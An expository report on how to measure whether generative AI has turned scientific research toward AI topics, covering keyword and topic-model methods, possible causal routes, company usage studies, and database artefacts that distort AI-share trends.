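# Measuring Whether Generative AI Has Turned Research Toward AI Topics

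## What it means for research to turn toward AI

Terms from artificial intelligence (AI), such as "machine learning" and "large language model", have spread through the titles and abstracts of scientific papers in most fields. They have spread fastest since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2025, AI-related papers made up between 5.8% and 8.8% of output in the natural sciences, depending on the field, up from less than 1% in 2010, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

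Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have tried to find out why AI has spread through the sciences. Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code, may have drawn scientists toward AI topics. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility directly in *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?*, using two million preprints. But AI had already been spreading through the sciences for years, and an AI term can appear in an abstract for several reasons.

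A research agenda is the set of questions that a researcher, a field or science as a whole is working on. Nobody keeps a register of these questions, so analysts infer them from papers. But papers come out months or years after researchers choose a question, and researchers may abandon a question without publishing anything on it. The words in a paper can also change while the question stays the same. For example, a radiologist who used to predict tumours with a standard regression may switch to a neural network, which adds an AI term to the abstract without changing the agenda.

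### Three roles for AI in a paper

In some papers AI is the subject: the authors study or discuss AI itself, whether they build it, test it or criticise it. An invented abstract of this kind might read:

> We interviewed 60 secondary-school teachers about pupils who use ChatGPT for homework. Most had changed the essays they set, but few had changed how they mark them.

AI as method means that the authors use AI to collect or analyse their data. Some studies call this "AI adoption".

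> We trained a neural network on 12,000 chest X-rays to detect early tuberculosis. It found 91% of confirmed cases, against 84% for the usual scoring system.

AI as working aid means that the authors used AI to write, code, search or find ideas, whatever the paper is about. Suppose that a chatbot wrote the statistical code for the following paper and tidied its English:

> We estimate the effect of a cut in bus fares on employment in four towns. Employment among people without a car rose by 1.2 percentage points within a year.

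All three roles can meet in one paper. Here the authors also drafted the text with a chatbot:

> We use a large language model to sort 9,000 student conversations with ChatGPT by the kind of help requested. Requests for explanations outnumber requests for finished answers by two to one.

Some papers both study AI and use it. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026), for example, studies AI's place in economics research, using a trained detector of AI-like prose as one of its instruments. It also acknowledges that one AI model drafted the text, another edited it and a third helped with the code.

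Suppose an analyst searches the four invented abstracts with a small dictionary, a list of words and phrases whose presence flags a paper as AI-related. The dictionary contains "artificial intelligence", "neural network", "large language model" and "ChatGPT".

| Invented abstract | AI as subject | AI as method | AI as working aid | Contains an AI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers and homework | yes | no | no | yes |
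| Chest X-rays | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bus fares | no | no | yes | no |
| Student conversations | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The AI share, which is the number of flagged papers divided by all papers in the same collection and period, is 75%. Yet AI is the subject of half these papers, the method in half and a working aid in half, so the share matches none of the three. It also leaves out the bus-fare paper, which was not flagged.

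The search measures AI mention, meaning that AI terms appear in the title or abstract for any reason. This suits some purposes. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, call it "engagement" and deliberately include everyone from AI developers to philosophers writing about AI ethics. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, object that a word search lumps together people who use AI, develop it and comment on it, and that critical commentary is growing fast. Their objection matters a good deal for research agendas. The teachers study exists because somebody took up a question about AI, whereas the X-ray study may continue a decades-old line of tuberculosis research.

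Abstracts also leave out many uses of AI as a method. When Castro-Torres and colleagues ran a language model on the methods sections of about 348,000 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*, it identified AI methods in 7.6% of the articles, compared with 2.1% when it used only the abstracts.

The gap is far wider for AI as a working aid, because authors seldom have a reason to name their writing or coding tools in an abstract. The help may show up in other ways, such as word choice. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) tracked 31 words that language models tend to overuse, including "underscore", "intricate" and "pivotal". None of these words belongs in an AI dictionary, but they appeared in engineering abstracts 82% more often after the release of ChatGPT than their earlier trend implied.

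Authors' own statements don't settle how common AI help is, either. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found an explicit disclosure in only 76 of some 75,000 full texts published since 2023, about 0.1%. In Cokyasar's sample of engineering articles, the figure for 2025 was 3.7%, and 79 of the 98 disclosing articles came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. Rates are much higher at two computer science conferences. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), 64% of papers submitted to ICLR and 40% of those at EMNLP carry a disclosure statement. The same statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. Differences this large probably reflect who asks for a statement at least as much as who uses the tools.

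Style and disclosure also identify different papers. Of the economics working papers Fourie examined that disclosed AI use, the detector flagged the prose of only about one in seven as AI-like. Around four in five of the disclosures that could be assessed reported work such as coding, data preparation or literature search, which does not affect the wording of an introduction. So if easier coding led an economist to take up the bus-fare question, AI would have changed a research agenda, but a keyword count would not detect the change.

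### Three strengths of claim

The claim that research has turned toward AI can be weak, moderate or strong. A hypothetical collection illustrates the difference. It has 100,000 papers from 2022, of which 5,000 mention AI, and 125,000 papers from 2025, of which 10,000 mention AI.

The weak form of the claim is that more papers concern AI, as subject or as method. Supporting it requires a rising AI share, measured in the same collection with the same dictionary throughout. A raw count is not enough. In the invented collection, the count doubled but the share rose by 60%, from 5% to 8%. Jedlička (2026) reports in *Quo Vadis?* that between 2015 and 2025 the yearly number of papers referring to artificial intelligence rose more than seventyfold across the *Nature* family of journals, but roughly fourteenfold in *Nature* itself, from about fifty to more than seven hundred. Part of the difference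 may be that the family publishes more than it used to.

The middle form adds the claim that generative AI caused part of the increase. To test this, an analyst needs a counterfactual trend, an estimate of what the AI share would have been had generative AI not been released. Suppose the share in the invented collection had been rising by half a percentage point a year up to 2022. On that trend it would have reached 6.5% in 2025, so the observed 8% is 1.5 points higher, a difference generative AI could account for. If the share had instead been growing by a fifth each year, it would have reached 8.6%, and the observed share would be below trend. The same figures can support the middle claim or count against it, depending on the shape of the earlier growth, so a study needs many years of data from before 2022.

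Even a clear departure from trend has more than one possible cause. Funding and publicity also changed after 2022, and other kinds of AI advanced. Cokyasar, who measures engineering prose against a projected trend, calls the design descriptive because it has no comparison group, since no comparable body of writing was unaffected by generative AI tools. A paper about ChatGPT could not exist without ChatGPT, so the middle claim is trivially true of every such paper. But the paper does not raise the AI share if its author would otherwise have written about another AI system.

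The strong form of the claim is that other questions lost attention as a result. A falling share of non-AI papers is not evidence for this, because that share falls whenever the AI share rises. In the invented collection, the non-AI share fell from 95% to 92% while the number of non-AI papers grew from 95,000 to 115,000. Some papers counted as AI, like the one on chest X-rays, are still about tuberculosis. To support the strong claim, an analyst would have to define topics without using AI terms, show that some of them fell below their earlier trends, and connect the fall to AI, for instance by following researchers who left those topics for AI.

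The best-known finding in this area comes from comparing papers that use AI with papers that do not. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that those using AI cover 4.63% less topical ground. They measured this by turning papers into points in a numerical space and comparing how widely batches of points spread. The finding is a reason to take the strong claim seriously, but most of the papers predate generative AI, and a group of papers can cover a narrower range of topics without having drawn anyone away from other work.

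### Counting words and finding themes

Keyword counting is the simpler of the two main ways to measure a turn toward AI. The analyst lists AI terms, searches each title and abstract for them, and tracks the share of papers flagged over time. Using words in papers to represent research problems goes back to co-word analysis, which Callon, Courtial and colleagues (1983) introduced in *From translations to problematic networks*. Co-word analysts record which words occur in the same documents and treat clusters of linked words as the themes of a field. Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*. They collected 594 AI terms from online glossaries, linked terms that appeared in the same paper, and identified 15 specialities, from expert systems to deep learning. Studies that count AI papers on a large scale usually ignore these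 links and check only whether each paper contains at least one term.

A topic model groups documents by the words or meanings they share, without being given the themes in advance. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the classic version from the early 2000s, a topic is a set of probabilities over words. "Gene" and "dna" may be likely in one topic, "brain" and "neuron" in another. The model treats each abstract as a mixture of topics, as if its author had picked a topic for each word and then drawn the word from that topic. An algorithm works backward from the words to topics and proportions that could plausibly have produced them. An early application used abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* for 1991 to 2001 to track which topics were becoming more common. A topic model can find AI vocabulary that nobody thought to put in a dictionary, but someone still has to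 decide which topics count as AI.

### AI in science before ChatGPT

Four dates matter for reading a chart of AI's share of science. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, grew quickly during the 2010s, and Hao and colleagues date the deep learning era from 2015. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, appeared in 2017. In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a transformer that could write passable prose, but people could use it mainly through a programming interface. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people needed only a web browser to use it.

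By that last date the spread was well under way. Duede and colleagues searched the abstracts of nearly 80 million papers in 20 fields and found that AI mention had grown about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, to nearly 9% of all papers. Their data stop when ChatGPT was a month old, so practically none of that growth can be its doing. (The 9% is not comparable with Stanford's figures for 2025, which come from another database and cover only the natural sciences, while Duede and colleagues include computer science.)

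Two other studies, using quite different measures, also find that growth steepened around 2015, some seven years before ChatGPT. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), which uses AI phrases in titles and abstracts to identify AI research, finds a sharp rise across many disciplines from 2015. Castro-Torres and colleagues, who had a language model identify where AI was used as a method, put the take-off at around 2015 in the physical sciences and engineering and around 2016 elsewhere. Gargiulo and colleagues found that AI research began spreading to other disciplines even earlier, after being most concentrated in computer science, mathematics and statistics in 2010.

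Growth after 2022 may differ from earlier growth in kind as well as speed. Jedlička, citing a survey of publications on generative AI, reports especially strong growth in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where researchers now study AI's effects on society. That would mean more papers with AI as their subject, like the one on teachers and homework. Some differences between fields are older, though. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which covers 38.9 million papers from 2010 to 2025, reports that AI was more common in medicine than in social science, as method or topic, before large language models arrived.

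## How generative AI could change what researchers study

A study of the turn toward AI should start with how generative AI could have caused it, and there are at least five possible routes. Chatbots may have become a research topic, made some questions easier to answer, or suggested new ones. Funders, journals and readers may reward AI work, and authors may add AI terms to work they would have done anyway. Each route would change papers in different ways, in different fields and after a different delay. An analyst who writes down these predictions before looking at the data has some chance of telling the routes apart. The predicted delays can only be rough, because an opinion piece can appear within weeks while a clinical trial takes years.

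### AI as something to study

ChatGPT raised questions that nobody could have studied before, such as whether it can pass a medical exam or how it affects homework. If questions like these have changed what researchers study, names such as "ChatGPT" and "generative AI" should appear in abstracts alongside ordinary methods like interviews, surveys and classroom trials. They should appear first in education, law, psychology and other fields that study people and institutions, as well as in medicine and in computer science, where researchers build and test the models.

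Papers about generative AI should appear after only a short delay. Commentaries could appear by January 2023 and small surveys by that spring, though results from a trial lasting a full school year are unlikely to appear before 2024. If most of a field's new AI papers use AI without studying it, research about generative AI explains little of the growth in that field's AI papers.

### Cheaper questions

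Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects that each take 12 weeks. The first needs 10 weeks of coding and 2 weeks of lab work, while the second needs 2 weeks of coding and 10 weeks of lab work. If AI cuts coding time by two thirds, the first project takes a little over 5 weeks and the second almost 11. A researcher who was indifferent between them now has a reason to choose the first.

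If generative AI changes research by this route, there should therefore be more work on questions that depend on code, text or existing digital data, and relatively less on those that need patients, fieldwork or wet laboratories. The shift should appear first in computational fields and the social sciences. A historian who has a language model sort 50,000 old newspaper articles will probably mention the model in the abstract, but a dictionary would miss most papers for which a chatbot only wrote the code, like the one on bus fares.

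The delay depends on when researchers took up the tools, which was often well after their release. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own. Use was still growing quickly in 2025. OpenAI (2026) counted a rise that year in weekly ChatGPT messages on advanced science and mathematics, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. Papers whose questions came from a chatbot's coding help might appear from late 2023, but most of those whose questions came from using coding agents would appear in 2026 or later. A dataset that ends in 2024 therefore provides little evidence about this route.

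### Questions suggested by AI

Researchers can also ask a chatbot what to work on. If thousands of them ask the same few models, they may get similar answers. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant quoted by 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, warns that research could concentrate on the same hot topics.

If chatbots are suggesting research questions, authors who share no co-authors, institutions or funders should start choosing more similar questions than before. This convergence could appear from late 2023 in fields with short projects, such as mathematics and computing, and perhaps two years later in laboratory sciences. The share of research on AI topics might not change at all, since a chatbot can also suggest questions about other subjects, such as soil bacteria.

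### Funding, journals and citations

Grants that reward AI work would change research agendas slowly. A funder that issued a call on generative AI in spring 2023 might choose the winners by the end of the year. The winners would hire staff in 2024 and publish their first papers in 2025. Journals can act faster, since a special issue announced in early 2023 could be out within the year. In both cases, AI terms should become more common after the call, in the fields and countries it covers. For grants, the increase should be larger among authors who acknowledge the grant than among similar authors without one.

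Citations are a more diffuse reward. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier evidence that AI research is cited more than other research. That evidence includes papers from before ChatGPT, so this incentive alone would produce steady growth in AI research, without a sudden break in late 2022.

The AI companies themselves now offer researchers a good deal of support:

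- OpenAI has committed more than $250 million through 2027 to outside research, including $50 million for an initiative called NextGenAI.
- In July 2026 it also promised 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to its models, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026).
- Anthropic has given free credits for its Claude models to selected projects since May 2025. In October 2026 it named 20 partner foundations, institutions and research groups in *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026).
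- It is also supporting up to 50 projects that use its research platform, Claude Science, with up to $30,000 in credits, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic, NVIDIA Move AI Agents Deeper into Scientific Workflows* (2026).

Government money also supports the US Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up American science with AI. Anthropic describes the mission as a multi-billion-dollar effort across industry, academia and government.

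Researchers can spend Claude credits only on Claude, so this kind of support should increase the use of AI as a method or working aid more than the number of papers about AI. It also came too late to explain a rise in 2023 or 2024. Some public funding came too early to be a response to ChatGPT. The US National Science Foundation launched its National AI Research Institutes in 2020, and papers from those grants were still coming out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though they would have mentioned AI without it.

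### Relabelling

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that textbooks also teach as machine learning. An author who called it "logistic regression" in 2021 could accurately call it "machine learning" in 2023. Authors can relabel a method on the day they submit a paper, so relabelling could show up in preprints within weeks of ChatGPT's release and in journals within months.

Relabelling existing work as AI research should be most common where ordinary statistics and machine learning overlap, as in engineering, medicine and economics. AI terms would become more frequent in titles and abstracts, while methods sections, reference lists and the authors' topics changed little. One check is to take authors who published both before and after 2022, hide the AI terms in their papers, and ask readers whether the later papers continue the earlier work. Grants and citations give authors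 a reason to relabel, so rewards and relabelling may well occur together.

| Route | Trace in papers | Fields likely to move first | Earliest likely sign | Effect on the AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as something to study | New names such as "ChatGPT" beside ordinary methods | Education, law, psychology, medicine, computer science | Early 2023 | Rises |
| Cheaper questions | More work on text, code and existing data | Computational fields, social sciences | Late 2023 for chatbots, 2026 for coding agents | Rises only if abstracts name AI as a method |
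| Questions suggested by AI | Unconnected authors choose similar questions | Mathematics, computing | Late 2023 | May not change |
| Funding, journals and citations | AI terms rise after a call, mostly among those it covers | Fields named in calls | 2023 for special issues, 2025 for grants | Rises |
| Relabelling | More AI terms, but the same methods, references and topics | Engineering, medicine, economics | Early 2023 | Rises |

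Timing alone can't distinguish relabelling from the study of chatbots, because both could raise the AI share in early 2023. Looking at which field the rise occurs in can help. Experimental chemists would hardly have had time to finish new experiments by that spring, so a sudden rise in their field then looks more like relabelling than a change in what they study.

### Why moderately good AI could make research less adventurous

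AI could also change how far researchers venture from what is already known. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) presents an economic model in which the effect depends on how capable the AI is. In the model, weak AI changes nothing, moderately capable AI makes scientists less ambitious, and highly capable AI makes them more ambitious.

In the model, which extends one by the economists Carnehl and Schneider, research questions are points on a line, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. A doctor who knows what a drug does at 10 mg and 50 mg can make a decent guess about 30 mg, but not about 100 mg. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which uncertainty grows with distance from a known point. If two known answers lie a distance *X* apart, the variance of a guess at distance *d* from one of them is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, which is largest halfway between them.

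Decision-makers such as doctors use this knowledge. Acting on a perfect answer is worth 1, and acting on a guess is worth 1 minus its variance divided by *q*, a number that sets how much imprecision they can tolerate. If the variance exceeds *q*, they don't act. Scientists earn rewards in proportion to how much a discovery improves these decisions. A discovery at distance *d* beyond the edge of knowledge is worth

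*d* − *d*²/(6*q*), for distances up to 3*q*.

The first term is the new ground the discovery opens up, and the second is the loss from uncertainty about the questions in between. The value peaks at *d* = 3*q*, but research takes more effort when the answer is more uncertain, so scientists generally choose a *d* between 2*q* and 3*q*.

Gans then gives the decision-makers an AI that perfectly answers any question between two known points, but only if the points are no further apart than the AI's range. A discovery within that range of the edge is now worth the full *d*, because the AI removes all uncertainty in between. Just past the limit, the value drops back to what the old formula gives.

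Take *q* = 1 and suppose research takes almost no effort. Without AI, the scientist goes to distance 3, where the discovery is worth 3 − 9/6 = 1.5. The table below compares that choice with stopping exactly at the AI's limit.

| AI's range | Value of stopping at the limit | Value of going to 3 | Scientist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3, as without AI |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2, less novel |
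| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4, more novel |

With a range of 2, the scientist gives up a third of the distance because decision-makers can make perfect use of the nearer discovery. Gans calls this "working to the AI". As the cost of research approaches zero, it happens for ranges from 1.5*q* up to 3*q*. Higher costs move these boundaries, and above a certain cost the less ambitious phase disappears.

Gans gives drug trials as an example, using illustrative figures. Researchers would normally raise the dose by 50–70% at a time, and they would ignore an AI that could fill gaps of only 10–15%. If it could fill gaps of 30–40%, they would shrink their steps to match. If it could fill gaps above 60%, they would take larger steps than before. Gans doesn't regard the smaller steps as a loss, because the combination of discovery and AI serves decision-makers better.

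The physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes something similar in his own work in *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post on Anthropic's website. He stopped fighting Claude and let it look for problems suited to its abilities. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, which Claude connected to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were at first correct but unremarkable, and specialists had to steer the work toward questions that mattered in their fields. This is one scientist's account, published by the company that makes Claude. Still, it shows AI's strengths directly influencing the choice of a question, whereas in Gans's model they do so only through the people who use the results.

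The model's assumption that AI can only fill gaps now looks dated, since AI systems have solved longstanding research problems, as Schwartz notes. But the basic trade-off does not depend on that assumption. If AI is much more useful for some questions than for others, researchers have a reason to choose those questions. An average across fields can mislead, because if AI is making researchers in one field more cautious and those in another more adventurous, the two effects may cancel out. Either effect could also occur without changing the AI share. For example, testing drug doses at smaller intervals adds no AI term to an abstract.

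### What scientists ask AI to do

In autumn 2026 three AI companies published studies of how scientists use their products. All three used automatic classifiers to sort large numbers of interactions.

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) is the study most directly relevant to how researchers choose questions. It analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in the company's free-access plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but 68% of the scientists had used the tools to explore or refine research ideas, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Scientists asked the AI to propose research questions in 23% of the messages about ideas, asked it to improve an existing idea in 36%, and brought a specific question of their own in 35%.

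The 68% figure includes every scientist who sent at least three such messages. Scientists sent an average of about 320 messages each (some 580,000 in all), so three messages are roughly 1% of the average scientist's total. The figure therefore shows that many scientists have tried AI for ideas, but not how much they rely on it.

The scientists also estimated how much time AI saves. 智东西 reports that, of the 251 who took part in a survey, those who answered this question thought coding would take 2.83 times as long without AI, and research administration 1.35 times as long. By these estimates, AI cuts coding time by about 65%, close to the two thirds in the example of the two projects. If the estimates are even roughly right, the relative time needed to study different questions has changed a good deal.

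Anthropic's results suggest a smaller role for idea generation. Its *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) classified about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 in Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code. Generating ideas and hypotheses was the main task in only 4.2% of Claude sessions and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Anthropic estimates that this task takes up 7.1% of researchers' time. Data analysis, which takes up 27.6%, was the main task in 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. These figures support the idea that AI makes some questions easier to study more than the idea that chatbots steer researchers' choice of topics. But OpenAI's 68% is a share of people, while Anthropic's 4.2% is a share of sessions, which explains part of the gap between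 them. Anthropic also notes that scientists may work out ideas in sessions labelled as something else.

The field and task labels are uncertain. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that Anthropic's classifier chose the right field for 83% of 5,000 synthetic test transcripts and the right task for 69%. It also reports that specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 5.0% of Claude sessions and 15.2% of Claude Code sessions. Fields that use the tools heavily would therefore tend to publish more AI papers even if the tools had not changed anyone's research question.

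Google's study, by Codreanu and colleagues, combines 15 million interactions with its Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed use some form of AI every day. They report saving almost seven hours a week, most of which goes back into research. They also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and "a tilt toward safer questions". The backlog suggests that many AI-assisted ideas never become papers, because experiments are now the bottleneck. Gans's model predicts this tilt for moderately capable AI, although AI models trained on existing literature might also steer people toward familiar questions. The tilt is the scientists' own impression, and nobody has yet checked it against their papers.

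All three companies sell the tools they studied and employ most of the lead researchers. OpenAI's sample consists of people who had signed up for its plan. It covers the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics and computer science, but not education or law, where AI should be most attractive as a subject. Outsiders can't inspect the companies' conversation logs. The research institute Ai2, however, released 258,935 queries to its own AI research assistant alongside *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), so anyone can analyse them.

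Even perfect logs would not show that a research agenda had changed, because a scientist may ask ChatGPT for ten research questions and then work on a different one. 许 reports that Liao considers how many AI-generated ideas end up in final papers an open question. OpenAI's access plan could help answer it. The company received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and planned to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. Comparing the later papers of lottery winners and losers would come much closer to measuring an effect on the choice of questions, although losers can pay for the same tools or win a seat in a later round, which would blur the difference between the groups.

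## Choosing the papers to count and what to divide by

To calculate an AI share, an analyst has to choose which papers to count and what to divide them by. Either choice can make the share rise even if no researcher has changed topic. A database may have gained abstracts, for example, or computer science may have grown faster than other fields.

### Where to find the papers

Preprint repositories are the quickest source of papers because authors post their work there before peer review. Bibliographic databases collect records from many journals and publishers. Of these databases, Scopus is sold by Elsevier, while PubMed and OpenAlex are open to anyone. The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, and a nonprofit runs OpenAlex. Grant databases list projects that funders have agreed to support.

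| Source | Fields | Speed | Abstracts | Field labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mainly physics, mathematics, computer science | Days | Practically all papers | Authors choose, moderators can change |
| bioRxiv | Biology | Days | Practically all papers | Authors choose |
| medRxiv | Medicine, public health | Days | Practically all papers | Authors choose |
| SocArXiv | Social sciences | Days to weeks | Most papers | Authors choose |
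| OpenAlex | All | Weeks to months | Large gaps for some publishers | An algorithm labels each paper |
| Scopus | All, but fewer works in the humanities | Months | Most papers | Follow the journal |
| PubMed | Medicine, life sciences | Days to months | Most research articles | Subject headings for many papers |
| Grant databases | Whatever the funder supports | Often years before the papers | Usually a project summary | Follow the funder's programmes |

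An analyst needs a repository to find out whether ChatGPT became a research topic within months of its release, because most journal articles from early 2023 report work that began before ChatGPT existed. Comparing education with chemistry requires OpenAlex or Scopus, because these four repositories hold few papers from either field. PubMed suits questions that are only about medicine.

Grants are the best source on what researchers planned to do, though grant databases usually leave out rejected proposals. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that the database now includes grants from more than 30 funders. It has been adding funders quickly, so an analyst should track each one separately. Otherwise, adding a funder with many AI projects would look like a turn toward AI.

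Field labels can also distort a comparison. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) uses Scopus's 27 fields, which are assigned by journal, so a radiology paper that uses a neural network counts as medicine if it appears in a medical journal. OpenAlex's algorithm also uses the paper's text, and could label the same paper computer science because of its AI vocabulary, which would hide part of the rise of AI in medicine. Labels based on journals avoid this problem, but they are little help in classifying papers from journals that publish every subject, such as *PLOS ONE*.

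### Abstracts that disappeared

A dictionary can only flag words that are in the record, and many records have no abstract. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) reports that in late 2024, OpenAlex had abstracts for 83% of journal articles from 2022 to 2024. Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit this information themselves, had them for 52%. Coverage also varies widely between publishers and has changed abruptly.

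OpenAlex has twice removed large numbers of abstracts. Kramer traces the first removal to a change in OpenAlex's code in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. This removal affected Springer Nature articles that are not open access (free to read). Augustyn (2023), in *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*, told an OpenAlex user group the following April that the latest copy of the database lacked abstracts found in earlier copies. An OpenAlex developer replied that OpenAlex had to remove them because of copyright and licensing problems.

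Elsevier's restriction followed in November 2024. Kramer estimated that OpenAlex would lose up to 11.5 million abstracts of closed Elsevier articles from all years, about 1.1 million of them from 2022 to 2024. Before the removal, OpenAlex had abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's recent articles. By September 2025 this had fallen to 22.5%, according to Library Learning Space (2025), a news site for librarians. Its summary dates both publishers' restrictions to November 2024, but the code change and Augustyn's message show that Springer Nature's began two years earlier.

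Both removals affected older papers too, so the AI share in a single recent copy of OpenAlex should not drop suddenly at either date. But it could if an analyst joined figures from copies made before and after a removal. Open access has also become more common, so older years have probably lost a larger proportion of their abstracts, which would distort the trend more gradually.

Suppose 10% of papers are about AI every year, and a dictionary finds all of those with abstracts but only 40% of those with just a title. If 60% of papers from 2015 have abstracts and 80% of papers from 2024 do, the measured AI share rises from 7.6% to 8.8%.

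Dropping the papers without abstracts would give the correct 10% in both years if AI is as common in the remaining papers as in the dropped ones. But Elsevier publishes many engineering journals, so losing its closed articles could change the mix of fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues used a copy of OpenAlex from 27 February 2025, after both removals, so they probably had few abstracts for either publisher's closed articles.

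Publishers can also add abstracts. Wiley started depositing them with Crossref in August 2023, and by the end of the year 77% of its current articles had one, according to Crossref's *I4OA Hall of Fame 2023 edition*. In a study based on Crossref, the effect of these new abstracts could easily be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT, which was released less than a year before Wiley began depositing them.

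Even when a record has an abstract, the text may be wrong. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, checked 10,000 English-language journal articles and found that 12% had faulty abstracts. Some contained only a conclusion, others a citation or a website's cookie notice. The proportion fell from 20.5% for articles published before 2000 to 10.8% for the 2010s and 6.5% for 2020 to 2025. If the dictionary missed every AI paper with a faulty abstract, a constant AI share of 10% would seem to rise from 8.9% in the 2010s to about 9.4% in the 2020s. This rise is much smaller than those in most published studies, and the true effect should be even smaller because some faulty abstracts do contain AI terms.

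Simple filters catch only some of these faults. Castro-Torres and colleagues excluded works with abstracts shorter than 200 characters, but that filter would miss the many abstracts that Kim and colleagues found cut off at exactly 200.

An analyst can guard against most of these problems by using a single copy of the database and plotting abstract coverage by publisher and year. Repeating the count with titles alone also helps because titles are rarely missing, though they contain fewer AI terms than abstracts. If the share rises among titles too, missing abstracts are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

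### Why the newest year is unreliable

Databases often take months to complete their records for a given year. In early 2026, OpenAlex discovered that about 3 million abstracts from 2024 to 2026 had never reached the interface that researchers use to download its data. It also cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works in the system that assigns topics. A study's search in 2025 could therefore have found fewer AI papers for 2024 than the same search would find now.

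Bianchini and colleagues searched Scopus in March 2025 and counted more than 600,000 AI papers for 2024, up from roughly 40,000 in 2000. Scopus had probably not finished adding papers from 2024 by then, which would make the 2024 count too low. The AI share may be too low as well, unless the delay affected all papers equally. Conference papers may arrive later than journal articles, and they are especially common in computer science, which accounts for 57% of the AI papers in the study. The simplest remedy is to leave out the newest year. An analyst who has saved older copies of the database can instead compare every year at the same age, for instance 2023 as it stood in March 2024 with 2024 as it stood in March 2025.

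The date used to count papers can also create an apparent trend. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, counted arXiv papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 780 for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025, an increase of 53%. A commenter pointed out that the search had dated papers by their latest revision. The December 2025 count therefore included older papers revised that month, while the December 2024 count omitted many papers that were revised later. When Woit counted by original submission date, the figures were 815 and 855, an increase of 5%.

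### When repositories change their rules

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced a stricter rule for computer science in *Attention Authors* (2025). Authors can now submit a review article, which summarises existing research, or a position paper, which argues for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted it. Moderators had previously accepted both at their discretion, as HKUST Library in Hong Kong explains. The technology news site 404 Media reports that arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Moderators may therefore have become stricter before the announcement, which makes it hard to know exactly when the effect began.

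The monthly totals show no obvious effect. *Article statistics for 2025*, from arXiv, lists 13,732 computer science papers submitted in October, 11,386 in November and 10,905 in December, but submissions normally drop at this time of year. The average for November and December was 81% of October's figure in 2025, the same as in 2022, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2022*.

The rule could still change the AI share. arXiv says it had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month. If the rule removed 500 papers, all about AI, from a month like October 2025, an AI share of 60% in computer science would fall to 58.5%, even though researchers were writing as much about AI as before. Some of the missing papers would also return months later, after passing peer review.

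SocArXiv made a much more direct change in November 2025, when it stopped accepting most new papers about AI topics for about three months to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). It still considered empirical social science about AI in society case by case. A fall in its AI share that winter would not show whether social scientists' interests had changed, so a study should leave those months out. SocArXiv also accepted only 3,162 new papers in 2025, so its AI share can vary a lot from month to month even without a policy change.

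New sources can change a collection too. In November 2025 OpenAlex rebuilt its database in an update called Walden. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that it added datasets, software and other material from thousands of repositories. In *Walden*, Haupka (2026) compared copies of the database from before and after the update for publication years 2018 to 2024. Journal records increased by only 1.25%, but repository records increased more than sixfold. An AI share calculated from all works could therefore differ a lot between the two copies, while one calculated from journal articles should hardly change.

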